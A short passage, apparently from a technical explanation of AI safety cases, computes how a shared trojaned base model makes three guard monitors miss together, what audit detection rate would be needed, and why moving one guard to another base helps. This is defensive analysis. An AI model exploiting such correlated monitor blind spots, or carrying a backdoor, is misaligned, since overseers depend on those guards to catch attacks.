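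A numerical target lets the team check whether the audit is strong enough. Suppose the target in the safety case is that all three guards miss together on fewer than 0.1% of attacks. Eslamimehr points out that if the chance of a shared cause exceeds the target, no improvement to the individual guards can meet it. Here that chance is 0.12%, which is too high. With the same 1% prior and three guards on one base, the audit would need a detection rate of at least 91.3%. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, the scans would have to catch 33 out of 33 trojaned models. Moving one guard to another base meets the target in the calculation without a better detector, provided that the guards' ordinary misses are close to independent. The team would have to show that independence with its own count of joint misses.
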